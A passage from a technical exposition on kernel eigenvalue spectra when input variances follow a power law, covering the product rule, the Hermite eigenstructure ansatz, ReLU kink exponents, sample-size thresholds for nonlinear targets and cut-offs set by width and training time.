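with no negative coefficients. Write the inputs along their principal directions as x_j = √σ_j·z_j, where the z_j are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Expanding the quadratic term gives the features √(2h_2)·x_jx_k, for j ≠ k, and √h_2·x_j². The mean square of √(2h_2)·x_jx_k is 2h_2σ_jσ_k. The feature √h_2·x_j² is the sum of a constant, √h_2·σ_j, and a varying part, √h_2·σ_j(z_j² − 1). The term h_0 already supplies a constant, so only the varying part adds a new direction, and its mean square is 2h_2σ_j². Both calculations give 2h_2 times a product of two input eigenvalues. For degree m, the same reasoning gives one eigenvalue

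λ ≈ c_m · σ_j σ_k ⋯ σ_l (m factors), with c_m = m!·h_m,

for every choice of m directions, including choices that repeat a direction.

Wortsman and Loureiro proved that the true eigenvalues lie within constant factors of these products, and that these factors do not depend on the input dimension d. The rule is approximate because features of different degrees overlap. For example, x_j² correlates with the constant, and x_j³ with x_j. The proof converts the products of coordinates into orthogonal polynomials and shows that this stretches or shrinks the features by at most a bounded factor. The proof first treats polynomial kernels, then extends to smooth kernels by truncating their Taylor series.

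Rizzi and colleagues sharpened the result for polynomial kernels. If the participation ratio R_0 of the inputs grows without limit as d grows, the ratio of each true eigenvalue to the value given by the rule tends to one. This condition holds for α from 0 to 1. When α is above 1, R_0 stays finite and the constant factors remain.

A case with three directions can be checked by hand. Let the input variances be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let the kernel be 1 + x·x' + ½(x·x')², so that c_0 = c_1 = c_2 = 1. Besides the constant, there are three features of degree 1 and six of degree 2. The table sorts them and lists the exact eigenvalues.

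| Rank | Feature | Product | Rule | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z_1 | σ_1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | z_2 | σ_2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | z_1² − 1 | σ_1² | 0.25 | 0.219 |
| 4 | z_3 | σ_3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | z_1z_2 | σ_1σ_2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 6 | z_1z_3 | σ_1σ_3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 7 | z_2² − 1 | σ_2² | 0.09 | 0.086 |
| 8 | z_2z_3 | σ_2σ_3 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 9 | z_3² − 1 | σ_3² | 0.04 | 0.039 |

Only the squares deviate, because they overlap with the constant, and the largest error is 12% even though R_0 is only 2.6. The order is the same in both columns, with a quadratic feature of the strongest direction ranking above the linear feature of the weakest one. If all three variances were 1/3, the spectrum would have two flat steps, with three eigenvalues of 0.33 and six of 0.11. Unequal variances spread out the eigenvalues within each step until the two groups overlap.

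### Above α = 1, the features inherit the exponent

Let σ_j = C·j^(-α), and consider the products of a single degree m. Each equals C^m times the product of m ranks, raised to the power −α. It exceeds a threshold ε when the product of the ranks is at most

L = (C^m/ε)^(1/α).

The number of eigenvalues above ε is therefore the number of ways to choose m ranks whose product is at most L, ignoring order. Number theorists solved this counting problem long ago. For m = 1 the answer is L. For m = 2, each first rank j leaves about L/j options for the second, and the sum of L/j is about L·log L. Each pair appears twice in this sum, so there are about ½L·log L pairs. With L = 1,000 the exact count is 3,550. Every further degree multiplies the count by another logarithm, and inverting the relation gives, up to constants,

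λ_i ∝ [(log i)^(m−1)/i]^α.

When α is above 1 and the total variance is fixed, C approaches a positive constant as d grows. All degrees then have the same exponent and differ only in constants and logarithmic factors, so a kernel with finitely many degrees has a = α up to logarithmic factors.

Because of the logarithms, a line fitted to a few hundred eigenvalues of a measured spectrum will underestimate the exponent by 10 to 20%. For m = 2, raising L from 10 to 100 increases the rank from 15 to 246 and reduces the eigenvalue by a factor of 10^α, so the slope is 0.82α instead of α. Between L = 100 and L = 10,000, or ranks 246 and 46,884, the slope is still only 0.88α.

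### Below α = 1, the spectrum has gaps

When α is between 0 and 1 and the total variance is 1, the largest input eigenvalue is 1/r_0, which shrinks roughly as d^(-(1−α)). The smallest shrinks roughly as 1/d. Products of degree m therefore range from about d^(-m(1−α)) down to d^(-m), and each additional factor lowers the top of the range by a power of d. The next degree starts at d^(-(m+1)(1−α)). It starts below the end of degree m, which leaves a gap, only if (m+1)(1−α) > m, or

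α < 1/(m+1).

For isotropic inputs, the eigenvalue spectrum has a gap after every degree. For any α > 0, only finitely many of these gaps remain, and for α > 1/2 even the eigenvalues of the linear and quadratic features overlap. The table shows the case α = 0.3 with d = 1,000 and all c_m = 1.

| Degree | Number of features | Largest eigenvalue | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.6 × 10^(-3) | 7.0 × 10^(-4) |
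| 2 | 500,500 | 3.1 × 10^(-5) | 4.9 × 10^(-7) |
| 3 | 167 million | 1.7 × 10^(-7) | 3.5 × 10^(-10) |
| 4 | 42 billion | 9.7 × 10^(-10) | 2.4 × 10^(-13) |

The eigenvalue drops 23-fold from the last linear feature to the first quadratic one, and 2.8-fold from degree 2 to degree 3. The largest degree-4 eigenvalue exceeds the smallest degree-3 eigenvalue, so those two degrees overlap. With isotropic inputs, the drop between consecutive degrees would be 1,000-fold. For α = 0.7, when features are sorted by decreasing eigenvalue, the first quadratic feature appears after about 90 linear ones.

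No single exponent describes such a spectrum. The eigenvalues of the linear features decay with slope α. Over many degrees the average slope is 1, because the eigenvalue near rank d^m is of order d^(-m) for every m. In between, the slope changes at each gap or overlap. An exponent fitted to the eigenvalues of a kernel matrix from weakly anisotropic data therefore depends on the range of ranks in the fit. Rizzi and colleagues conclude that a capacity condition, which assumes a single exponent a, cannot describe learning in this regime.

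### A layer with random weights

The product rule describes a fixed kernel, which corresponds to a network of infinite width. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (Paquette, Xiao and Zhu, 2026) studies one layer with a finite number N of neurons. The inputs x are Gaussian with d dimensions and input exponent α > 1. Each neuron outputs f(w·x), where w is a vector of random Gaussian weights and f is a polynomial of degree p. The paper analyzes the N by N feature covariance of these outputs, taken over the inputs with the weights fixed.

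Their theorem states that, with probability approaching one as N grows, the i-th eigenvalue is within constant factors of

[(log(i+1))^(p−1)/i]^α

for all i up to a constant times N/(log N)^(p+1). For the remaining ranks up to N, the upper and lower bounds differ by powers of log N. The input exponent again passes through unchanged, and the logarithms match those from counting products of degree p.

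*Power Law Covariance Is Great* (Paquette, 2025) sketches the proof for f(y) = y². For two neurons with weights w and w', the average product of their outputs is 2(wᵀCw')² plus a term from the neurons' mean outputs, where C is the input covariance. That term shifts the other eigenvalues by at most one rank. The square (wᵀCw')² is an inner product of the pairwise products of w's entries with those of w', weighted by σ_jσ_k. The layer therefore randomly projects a space with variances σ_jσ_k onto N neurons. The projection nearly preserves the leading directions, and the rest are too weak to disturb them. Paquette concludes that "polynomial nonlinearity does very little" to the spectrum.

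The nonlinearity does change how far the power law extends. With 10,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs, the feature covariance of a linear layer has only 1,000 nonzero eigenvalues. Squaring the outputs gives about d²/2 products of the d inputs, so the decay can continue through all 10,000 eigenvalues. When the outputs of N neurons are raised to a power p ≥ 2, the theorem requires d to exceed N^(1/p) by a small power of N.

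The theorem covers only polynomials, Gaussian inputs and α > 1, but Paquette and colleagues also ran experiments outside these conditions. With α = 1.31, the leading eigenvalues of a layer of ReLU neurons, which output max(0, w·x), decayed at the expected rate. The tail lay above the power law but fell as the width grew. They also compared centred CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian data of the same covariance. For ReLU, the two spectra agreed within a few percent. For f(y) = y³, the image spectrum was up to 30% higher because it also depends on the fourth and higher moments of the inputs.

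The logarithms also appeared in their fits. Over ranks 11 to 200, the spectra for quadratic and cubic activations had slopes between −1.06 and −1.17, shallower than the input slope of −1.31. The count of pairs above predicts a slope of −1.08 for m = 2 between ranks 15 and 246. Extending the theorem to ReLU is an open problem because ReLU contains infinitely many polynomial degrees, each with its own logarithmic correction.

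### The Hermite eigenstructure ansatz

The product rule gives only the eigenvalues. Karkada and colleagues proposed a formula, the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz, that also gives the eigenfunctions. An ansatz is an assumed form of the answer that its proponents then test.

Hermite polynomials are the orthogonal polynomials for a standard Gaussian variable. The first four, scaled to mean square one, are 1, z, (z² − 1)/√2 and (z³ − 3z)/√6. According to the ansatz, each eigenfunction is a product of Hermite polynomials in the standardised principal coordinates z_j, and its eigenvalue is the coefficient c_m times the matching product of σ_j. The eigenfunctions are then the same for every rotation-invariant kernel. The kernel affects only the coefficients c_m, and through them the order of the eigenfunctions.

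Some rotation-invariant kernels, such as the Laplace kernel, depend on the lengths of the inputs as well as their inner product. For these, Karkada and colleagues take the coefficients from the kernel's values on a sphere, where the distance between two points depends only on their inner product. The sphere's radius is the root-mean-square length of the inputs. A Gaussian kernel of width w, for example, has c_m proportional to w^(-2m), so each additional factor multiplies the eigenvalue by σ_j/w².

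The reasoning behind the ansatz resembles the product rule. If each degree has much more variance than the next, the eigenfunctions of low degree settle first, and each later one must be orthogonal to them. Orthogonalising 1, z, z², … in this order under a Gaussian distribution produces the Hermite polynomials. Karkada and colleagues proved two theorems for Gaussian data:

- For the Gaussian kernel, the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions converge to the ansatz as the kernel's width grows.
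- For a kernel that depends only on the inner product, they converge as ε goes to zero if each coefficient c_(m+1) is at most ε·c_m, with an error proportional to ε.

In both limits the kernel becomes nearly constant. The theorems are still informative because they give the relative sizes of all the smaller eigenvalues, which control what the learner picks up after the first sample.

### Learning curves from covariance and labels

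Karkada and colleagues tested the ansatz with the Gaussian kernel, the Laplace kernel, and the NNGP and tangent kernels of ReLU networks. The data were CIFAR-5m (about five million synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10), SVHN, and ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. For four combinations of kernel and dataset, they diagonalised the kernel matrix and found that its eigenvalues closely matched the predicted ones. They also grouped the eigenfunctions by eigenvalue, and each predicted group overlapped mainly with the matching measured group.

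Karkada and colleagues then predicted test errors from the eigenvalues, which come from the image covariance, and the target's coefficients, which come from the labels. For Gaussian data, each coefficient would be the average product of the labels and one Hermite polynomial. Real images are not exactly Gaussian, so the polynomials are not orthogonal and this method counts some of the target's variance more than once. They therefore orthogonalised the polynomials' values on the sample, in order of increasing degree, before taking the averages. The coefficients do not depend on the kernel, so the same set can be used for every kernel.

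The predicted curves matched the measured ones for single Hermite polynomials, for two-class versions of the real labels, and for random targets of adjustable difficulty. For the polynomial targets, the theory also predicted how many samples kernel regression needs to reach an error of 0.5, including the constant factor. Unlike the earlier comparisons on MNIST, these predictions did not require building or diagonalising a kernel matrix, so this is a stronger test.

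### Where the ansatz fails

Karkada and colleagues identified three conditions and confirmed experimentally that breaking any one of them usually spoils the agreement.

The ansatz is accurate only when the coefficients fall fast enough that c_m is much larger than σ_1·c_(m+1). A Gaussian kernel on one-dimensional Gaussian data illustrates this, because its eigenvalues are known exactly and each is a fixed multiple of the one before. For σ/w² = 0.01, the ansatz gives a multiple of 0.01, and the exact value is 0.0098. For σ/w² = 0.1, the ansatz gives 0.1, and the exact value is 0.084. This error compounds with degree, so the predicted eigenvalue at degree 4 is about twice the true one. For σ/w² = 1, the ansatz predicts no decay, while the exact multiple is 0.38.

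For kernels with a kink at x = x', such as the Laplace kernel and the ReLU tangent kernel, the inputs must also have a large participation ratio R_0. The sphere approximation requires all inputs to have similar lengths, and for Gaussian data the relative variance of the squared length is 2/R_0. With α = 1 and 1,000 dimensions, R_0 is 34, so the standard deviation of the squared length is about 24% of its mean. In some experiments, Karkada and colleagues partly equalised the variances of the images to raise R_0, so the agreement there applies to flatter spectra than those of the original images. The Gaussian kernel is smooth and does not need a large R_0.

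Finally, the data must be close enough to Gaussian. Agreement worsened from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST to a table of mushroom characteristics. The simpler datasets fit worse because their principal coordinates are further from Gaussian.

For kinked kernels, the coefficients c_m eventually grow faster than any exponential, so the predicted eigenvalues of high degree grow without limit. Karkada and colleagues roughly estimate that the largest eigenvalue of each degree stops falling near degree r_0, the ratio of the total variance to σ_1. With α = 1 and 1,000 dimensions, r_0 is between 7 and 8. They stop the series earlier, usually between degrees 5 and 10 depending on the data, and still get accurate predictions.

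### The kink and the exponent 1 + 1/d

For very wide ReLU networks, Velikanov and Yarotsky (2021), in *Universal scaling laws in the gradient descent training of neural networks*, found a different exponent, a = 1 + 1/d, where d is the input dimension. This formula does not contain the input exponent α.

The exponent comes from the behaviour of the kernel for nearly equal inputs. The ReLU function has a corner at zero, and as a result the tangent kernel contains a term proportional to −|x − x'|. Elsewhere the kernel is smooth. Over a small region, this term depends only on the difference between the inputs, so the eigenfunctions of high rank are approximately waves, and their eigenvalues are the term's Fourier transform. In d dimensions, the transform of −|x − x'| falls as f^(-(d+1)) at frequency f. A transform that falls as f^(-κ) gives a = κ/d, so

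λ_i ∝ i^(-(d+1)/d) = i^(-(1+1/d)).

Smoother kernels have a larger exponent. The NNGP kernel's leading non-smooth term is |x − x'|³, which gives 1 + 3/d. For activations that raise the positive part of their input to the power q, the exponent of the tangent kernel is 1 + (2q−1)/d unless q is a half-integer. Depth changes only the constant in front, and so does the input distribution if its density is smooth and falls off fast enough. Stretching one input direction tenfold therefore changes the constant but not the exponent.

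*On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proved the exponent (d+1)/d for fully connected ReLU networks of any depth, on general domains and input distributions. Earlier proofs for deep networks required inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere. *Optimal Rates for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent under Neural Tangent Kernel Regime* (2020) gives 1 + 1/(d−1) rather than 1 + 1/d because its inputs lie on a sphere, whose surface in d-dimensional space has d − 1 dimensions.

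The eigenvalues of kernels without a kink need not follow a power law in fixed dimension. *A Spectral Analysis of Dot-product Kernels* (2020) distinguishes polynomial, geometric and faster-than-geometric eigenvalue decay on a sphere, depending on the kernel's Taylor coefficients. The kernels of ReLU networks have polynomial decay.

### Which ranks each result governs

For a ReLU network on inputs with α = 1.3 and d = 1,000, the result that features inherit the input exponent suggests a feature exponent near 1.3, while the result based on the ReLU's kink gives 1.001. Both can hold because they take different limits.

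| Setting | Limit | Feature exponent a |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial kernel, α > 1 | d grows, degree fixed | α, up to logarithms |
| Polynomial kernel, 0 < α < 1 | d grows, degree fixed | no single value |
| Random polynomial layer, α > 1 | width grows, with d at least a set power of it | α, up to logarithms |
| ReLU tangent kernel | d fixed, rank grows | 1 + 1/d |

If d grows at fixed degree, each feature involves only a few input directions, and their variances determine its eigenvalue. If d stays fixed and the eigenvalue rank grows, the features eventually oscillate rapidly in every direction, including the weakest. The input variances then affect only the constant factor, and the kink determines the slope of the eigenvalue decay.

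The rank beyond which the kink determines the eigenvalue decay increases steeply with d, as Velikanov and Yarotsky saw in their computed spectra. As a rough estimate, the asymptotic law should need polynomials of degree at least about d. The number of linearly independent polynomials of degree up to d in d variables is 70 when d = 4, about 185,000 when d = 10, and about 140 billion when d = 20. Velikanov and Yarotsky's experiments with two and four input dimensions and 10,000 data points could therefore reach the exponent 1 + 1/d, but an experiment on the pixels of a photograph could not.

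This affects how much error comes from fitting noisy labels. Without a ridge, the variance is s²(a − 1), which would be only s²/d if a = 1 + 1/d. But with n samples, the relevant exponent is the local one around rank n. If the local exponent near rank 10,000 is 1.2, noise adds 0.2s² to the error, 200 times as much as s²/d for d = 1,000. No theorem yet gives the local exponent of a ReLU tangent kernel on strongly anisotropic inputs. The evidence that it stays near α at moderate ranks comes from the random-layer experiments of Paquette and colleagues.

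## Sample sizes needed for nonlinear targets on power-law inputs

When all input directions have equal variance, kernel ridge regression needs about d^m samples to learn the degree-m part of a target. Wortsman and Loureiro, and later Rizzi and colleagues, worked out how this number changes when the input variances follow a power law with exponent α. For α below 1, it can fall to about d^(m(1−α)) or stay at d^m, depending on which input directions the target uses.

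In this setting the inputs are Gaussian with variances σ_j = j^(-α)/r_0, where r_0 = Σ j^(-α) makes the total variance 1. The kernel is a polynomial of fixed degree in x·x' with nonnegative coefficients h_m. The target is also a polynomial, and any part of it whose degree exceeds the kernel's acts like extra label noise. As the dimension d grows, the number of samples n grows as d^κ. For example, d = 10,000 and κ = 1.5 give a million samples.

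### Strong and weak features of the same degree

For α below 1, the product rule implies that the eigenvalues of degree-m features range from about d^(-m(1−α)), for the m-th power of the strongest input direction, to about d^(-m), for the m-th power of the weakest.

The learner recovers the features whose eigenvalues exceed the effective regularization ν. The eigenvalues of each degree m add up to about h_m. If the sample is too small to resolve a degree, that degree contributes about h_m/ν to df1(ν), exactly as a ridge of size h_m would. When κ is not an integer, this gives

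ν ≈ (δ + Σ_{m>κ} h_m)/n.

So ν is of order 1/n even without a ridge. The m-th power of the first principal coordinate becomes learnable at n ≈ d^(m(1−α)), and the m-th power of the last at n ≈ d^m.

For d = 10,000, α = 0.5 and m = 2, the square of the first coordinate needs 10^4 samples and the square of the last needs 10^8, up to constants. Solving the equation for ν gives the constants for a specific kernel. With the kernel 1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6 + t⁴/24, where t = x·x', and no ridge, the learner recovers half of the first feature's coefficient at about 35,000 samples and half of the last one's at about 120 million. If the input variances were equal, all 50 million quadratic features would be half recovered at about 46 million samples.

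Between the two extremes, the learner picks up quadratic features slowly. With a million samples, only about 4,600 of the 50 million quadratic features have eigenvalues above ν.

### How fast the target must decay

Whether a few thousand features are enough depends on the target. Rizzi and colleagues study targets whose squared coefficient on the product of directions i_1, …, i_m is proportional to

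(i_1 i_2 ⋯ i_m)^(-2ω).

The exponent ω measures how fast the target's coefficients fall as its features depend on weaker input directions. It differs from the target exponent b, which describes the decay over all features sorted by eigenvalue.

The critical value is ω = 1/2, because the sum of i^(-2ω) converges only when ω is larger than that. With d = 10,000 and ω = 1, products of the 100 strongest directions account for about 99% of the quadratic part of the target. With ω = 0.25, they account for less than 1%, and most of the quadratic part comes from products of weak directions.

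For α below 1, Rizzi and colleagues found two cases:

- If ω > 1/2, the learner recovers every degree below κ/(1−α), so a degree-m component needs about d^(m(1−α)) samples.
- If ω < 1/2, it recovers only the degrees below κ, so a degree-m component still needs about d^m samples, whatever α is.

With α = 0.5, d = 10,000 and ten million samples (κ = 1.75), the learner recovers the cubic part of a fast-decaying target but only the linear part of a slowly decaying one.

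When ω is below 1/2 and n is a multiple of d^κ for a whole number κ, the learner recovers part of the degree-κ component. The recovered share depends mildly on ω. For the kernel above with α = 0.5 and n = 2d, shrinkage removes 16% of the linear part when ω = 0 and 11% when ω = 0.25.

Wortsman and Loureiro had already found the same threshold for a Hermite kernel, whose eigenfunctions are Hermite polynomials by construction. Their theorem requires α < 1 and a non-integer κ, because the proof needs many more samples than resolved features. They also ran simulations with d = 100 and a target that summed the first three Hermite polynomials of one coordinate. When the target used the first coordinate, the error for α = 0.9 approached zero over a range of sample sizes where the error for isotropic inputs had levelled off. When it used the last coordinate, the error levelled off at the same height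 for every α.

Their conclusion that anisotropy can only help is true of the power of d when α is below 1, but not of the constant in front. In the worked example, the square of the last coordinate takes 120 million samples to reach the halfway point, compared with 46 million for isotropic inputs, because its eigenvalue is only a quarter as large.

The formula d^(m(1−α)) also becomes unreliable near α = 1, where natural images lie. With d = 1,000 and α = 0.9, it gives 4 samples for a quadratic feature of the first direction. But that feature's eigenvalue is c_2/r_0², with r_0 = 10.5, so the requirement is closer to r_0² ≈ 110 samples, still far below the million needed for isotropic inputs.

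### Bias drops and variance peaks at different sample sizes

With isotropic inputs, every drop in bias comes with a peak in variance. All degree-m features have the same eigenvalue, which crosses ν at n ≈ d^m. The learner then fits the signal in these features all at once, which lowers the bias, but df2 also becomes comparable to n, which raises the variance s²·df2/(n − df2).

Power-law inputs spread these crossings out. A target with ω > 1/2 depends mainly on a few features that cross ν early. They add little to df2, so the bias drops with only a small increase in variance. Most of the degree-m features cross only at n ≈ d^m. The variance peaks there, but the bias hardly drops because those features contribute almost nothing to the target.

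For d = 10,000 and α = 0.25, the bias drops at about 10^3, 10^6 and 10^9 samples, as the learner picks up the linear, quadratic and cubic parts. The variance peaks at about 10^4 and 10^8. With around a million samples, the learner can pick up the quadratic part while the variance is only about 1% of s², ignoring constants. With more data, the error from label noise rises again near 10^8 samples, and no drop in bias offsets it.

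Bias drops and variance peaks can also coincide. For α = 0.5, the quadratic part becomes learnable at n ≈ d, where the linear features cause their variance peak. If ω is below 1/2, bias drops and variance peaks stay together at n ≈ d^m, as in the isotropic case.

### Why the peaks flatten as α nears 1

Solving the equations of Rizzi and colleagues for the kernel above, without a ridge, gives the height of the first variance peak.

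| Input exponent α | Height of the variance peak near n = d |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28s² |
| 0.5 | 0.24s² |
| 0.9 | 0.09s² |

As α rises, the leading directions take a larger share of the fixed total variance, so a typical degree-m feature has only about (1−α)^m times its isotropic eigenvalue. For α = 0.9 and m = 2, that is 1%. The higher degrees still act as a ridge of the same size, which keeps ν well above most of the degree-m eigenvalues when n is near d^m. The learner therefore fits each of those features only slightly, and squaring these small fractions makes df2 much smaller than df1. As α → 1, the peak vanishes, and so does the constant variance that holds for α above 1, so the two regimes agree at α = 1.

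The variance between the peaks is also higher when α is large. Halfway between two peaks, at κ = 1.5, it falls as d^(-0.5) for any α up to 0.5, but only as d^(-0.125) for α = 0.8. With d = 10,000 and constants ignored, these are 1% and 32% of s². The decay is slower because, for α above 1/2, the features of the next degree with eigenvalues near ν dominate df2, and the ratio of their number to n falls more slowly as d grows.

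### Strongly anisotropic inputs: abrupt and gradual learning

When α exceeds 1, r_0 approaches a constant. The inputs then behave as if they had a fixed dimension, and n = d^κ samples amount to a very large dataset. The outcome again depends on whether ω is above or below 1/2.

For ω < 1/2, learning is abrupt. Without a ridge, n samples resolve roughly n features, but these come from every degree, because high-degree products of strong directions can be as strong as low-degree products of weak ones. Learning the weakest degree-κ features therefore takes more than d^κ samples, by a factor that grows with d but more slowly than any power of d. Most of the degree-κ part of a slowly decaying target lies on these features. When d is large, the learner therefore recovers essentially none of that part at n = 2d^κ or 100d^κ, but all of it at n = d^(κ+ε) for any fixed ε > 0.

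A fixed ridge delays learning further because it keeps ν near δ/n. The weakest degree-m features have eigenvalues near d^(-mα), so the learner needs about d^(mα) samples. For d = 10,000 and α = 1.5, learning the linear part of such a target takes about 10^6 samples, compared with slightly more than 10^4 without a ridge. With the ridge, the requirement is higher than in the isotropic case, so the rule that anisotropy can only help fails for α above 1.

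For ω > 1/2 there are no thresholds, and the bias falls as a power of n:

- without a ridge, as n^(-(2ω−1)) for ω up to α + 1/2 and as n^(-2α) beyond that;
- with a fixed ridge, as n^(-(2ω−1)/α) for ω below α + 1/2 and as n^(-2) above it.

These are the classical rates with a = α and b = 2ω. The feature eigenvalues decay with the same exponent as the input eigenvalues. The feature with the i-th largest eigenvalue has a product of ranks of about i, up to logarithmic factors, so its squared target coefficient falls as i^(-2ω). For example, with α = 1.5 and ω = 1, the bias falls as n^(-1) without a ridge and as n^(-2/3) with one.

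Rizzi and colleagues combine the ridgeless results in a phase diagram with α on one axis and ω on the other.

| Input exponent | Target decay | Behaviour of the bias without a ridge |
|---|---|---|
| α < 1 | ω < 1/2 | degree m learned gradually around n ≈ d^m |
| α < 1 | ω > 1/2 | degree m learned at n ≈ d^(m(1−α)) |
| α > 1 | ω < 1/2 | degree m learned abruptly, just above n ≈ d^m |
| α > 1 | 1/2 < ω < α + 1/2 | falls as n^(-(2ω−1)) |
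| α > 1 | ω > α + 1/2 | falls as n^(-2α) |

The regions join smoothly at α = 1. For ω > 1/2, the highest learnable degree κ/(1−α) grows without limit as α approaches 1 from below, so any given degree eventually becomes learnable. For ω < 1/2, the fraction of the degree-κ part that the learner fails to learn at n ≈ d^κ rises to 100%.

Comparing two values of α at the same ω can be misleading because the eigenfunctions depend on the input covariance, so a fixed ω describes different functions for different α. Defining the target directly on the inputs avoids this problem.

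### Single-index targets

A single-index target f*(x) = g(v·x) depends on the inputs only through their projection onto an index vector v, which is scaled so that v·x has variance 1. Direction i contributes a share w_i² = σ_i v_i² of that variance. If g has coefficient g_m on the m-th Hermite polynomial, the target's coefficient on a product of directions i_1, …, i_m is proportional to g_m w_{i_1} ⋯ w_{i_m}. The shares w_i² therefore determine where the target lies in the spectrum.

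If v has independent random entries of equal variance, w_i² falls as i^(-α) on average, which gives ω = α/2. If v_j² ∝ j^(-p), then ω = (α + p)/2. If the index lies along a single principal direction, each degree involves a single feature, and the first and last directions behave like the limits ω → ∞ and ω → −∞. With isotropic inputs, the choice of index would not matter.

| Index vector v | ω | Samples for the quadratic part, α = 0.5, d = 10,000 | Bias without a ridge, α = 1.5 |
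|---|---|---|---|
| first principal direction | ∞ | 10^4 | n^(-3) |
| power law, p = 1 | (α + 1)/2 | 10^4 | n^(-1.5) |
| spread evenly | α/2 | 10^8 | n^(-0.5) |
| last principal direction | −∞ | 10^8 | degree m stays unlearned until n exceeds d^m |

Results for the evenly spread index differ most between the two values of α. For α below 1, ω = α/2 is below 1/2, so spreading the index evenly loses the whole advantage of anisotropy. For α above 1, the same index gives a bias that falls as n^(-(α−1)), because the strong directions dominate the projection v·x even when v is spread evenly. With d = 10,000, the ten strongest directions account for 77% of the variance of v·x for α = 1.5 and 2.5% for α = 0.5.

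When the index follows a power law and α is below 1, the lower threshold d^(m(1−α)) requires p > 1 − α. For α = 0.9, as in many images, p only has to exceed 0.1, so an index weighted slightly toward the leading directions is enough.

The results above are for fixed kernels, but the input covariance also matters for a trained neuron. In *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data*, Braun, Minh and Imaizumi (2025) bound the sample size in terms of an effective dimension instead of d.

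### Proofs, a conjecture and simulations

The bias and variance formulas are proved for α < 1, provided that the kernel contains terms of degree above κ, which act as a ridge. For α > 1, Rizzi and colleagues only sketch a proof, and it requires a ridge that stays above a positive constant because the tail sum vanishes. The ridgeless results for α > 1, including the abrupt regime and the constant variance, therefore rely on formulas that are unproved in that range. The product rule also holds only up to constant factors there, so the theory gives rates but not exact errors.

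The single-index results also rest on a conjecture. The coefficients g_m w_{i_1} ⋯ w_{i_m} refer to Hermite polynomials, which are not exactly the eigenfunctions of a polynomial kernel. Rizzi and colleagues conjecture that, for any threshold u, the part of the target on eigenfunctions with eigenvalues below u matches the part on the corresponding Hermite polynomials, with a relative error that vanishes as d grows. This is weaker than requiring each eigenfunction to be a Hermite polynomial, but it suffices for the error because the bias formula depends on the target only through these cumulative sums.

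The conjecture was checked for the kernel (2 + x·x')³ with d = 35 and a random index, using 10,000 samples to estimate the eigenfunctions. The cumulative curves agreed closely for several values of α on both sides of 1. Karkada and colleagues' learning-curve predictions for images indirectly support the conjecture, since they also treat the eigenfunctions as Hermite polynomials, but their proofs cover only limiting kernels.

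The simulations of the single-index bias used n = 0.8d, with d increasing:

- For an index along the first direction and α = 0.35, the bias approached the predicted nonzero value.
- For the same index and α = 1.5, it fell at the predicted rates, with and without a ridge.
- For power-law indices with α = 0.8 and a cubic g, the theory puts every degree below 5 within reach at this sample size, and the bias did go to zero.
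- For power-law indices with α above 1, it followed the predicted rates on both sides of ω = α + 1/2.

In separate runs with pure-noise labels, the variance fell at the predicted rate when n = 0.8d^0.7 and levelled off at the predicted constant when κ was an integer.

These runs test the exponents at sample sizes up to about d, where the agreement is good. They do not follow a single learning curve through a bias drop at d^(m(1−α)) and on to a later variance peak at d^m. The curves that show this separation are schematics drawn from the formulas. A direct test would take a lot of compute, because the quadratic peak already requires thousands of samples at d = 100, and the powers of d become clearly distinct only at much larger d.

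## Limits set by network width and training time

Kernel theory usually describes a learner with unlimited features that trains until it reaches the exact solution. A real network has a finite number of weights and trains for a finite number of steps. Both limits act much like a finite sample size, cutting off the same eigenvalue spectrum at some rank.

### Three cut-offs on one spectrum

With n samples, a model can learn roughly n directions. Width imposes a similar limit. In a model with N random features, each feature is a random mixture of the kernel's features √λ_i·φ_i, and training changes only the weights on these mixtures. The model can therefore represent only an N-dimensional space of functions. Features with large eigenvalues dominate every mixture, so this space contains most of each leading direction and little of any direction far beyond rank N. As a result, the model can recover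 only about the first N directions, however much data it is trained on.

The time limit follows from a short derivation. Suppose that data and features are unlimited, and that gradient descent minimises half the mean squared error, starting from zero and taking very small steps. Let t be the step size times the number of steps. If u_i is the learned coefficient on φ_i, the corresponding weight is u_i/√λ_i. The downhill slope of the loss along that weight is √λ_i(v_i − u_i), which is also the speed at which the weight moves. Multiplying by √λ_i gives

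du_i/dt = λ_i(v_i − u_i), and hence u_i = v_i(1 − e^(-λ_i t)).

Each direction converges exponentially with a time constant of 1/λ_i, which is i^a for a power law. By time t, gradient descent has therefore learned about the first t^(1/a) directions. The smallest of the three numbers sets the error:

excess risk ∝ k^(-(b−1)), with k = min(n, N, t^(1/a)),

as long as label noise and saturation are negligible.

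For example, let a = 1.5 and b = 1.8, with a million samples, 10,000 features and t = 100,000. Ignoring constants, the three limits are as follows.

| Resource | Amount | Directions resolved | Error from this limit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples n | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.00002 |
| Random features N | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.0006 |
| Training time t | 100,000 | 2,150 | 0.002 |

Training time limits the error here. If λ_i = i^(-1.5), gradient descent misses 4% of the coefficient at rank 1,000, 37% at rank 2,150 and 90% at rank 10,000. If also v_i² = i^(-1.8), the missing parts add up to an error of 0.0017, about 0.1% of the target's variance. Training ten times longer would make width the limit, and more time or data would then help little.

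Gradient descent becomes unstable if the step size exceeds 2/λ_1, so reaching t = 100,000 with λ_1 = 1 takes at least 50,000 steps.

The time limit, unlike the other two, depends on the feature exponent a. With a = 3 and everything else unchanged, training resolves only 46 directions, and the error is about 0.05.

### Features and samples are interchangeable

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, 2022) derived the error when n and N are both finite. Their inputs are Gaussian, with M hidden coordinates whose variances follow a power law. The model's N features are random mixtures of these coordinates. The target is a random linear function of all M coordinates, so v_i² is proportional to λ_i and b = a. They train to the exact solution, so their analysis does not cover the effect of training time.

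Let k be the smaller of n and N, and let K be the larger. In the notation used here, their result without a ridge or label noise is

excess risk ∝ kν/(1 − k/K), with df1(ν) = k.

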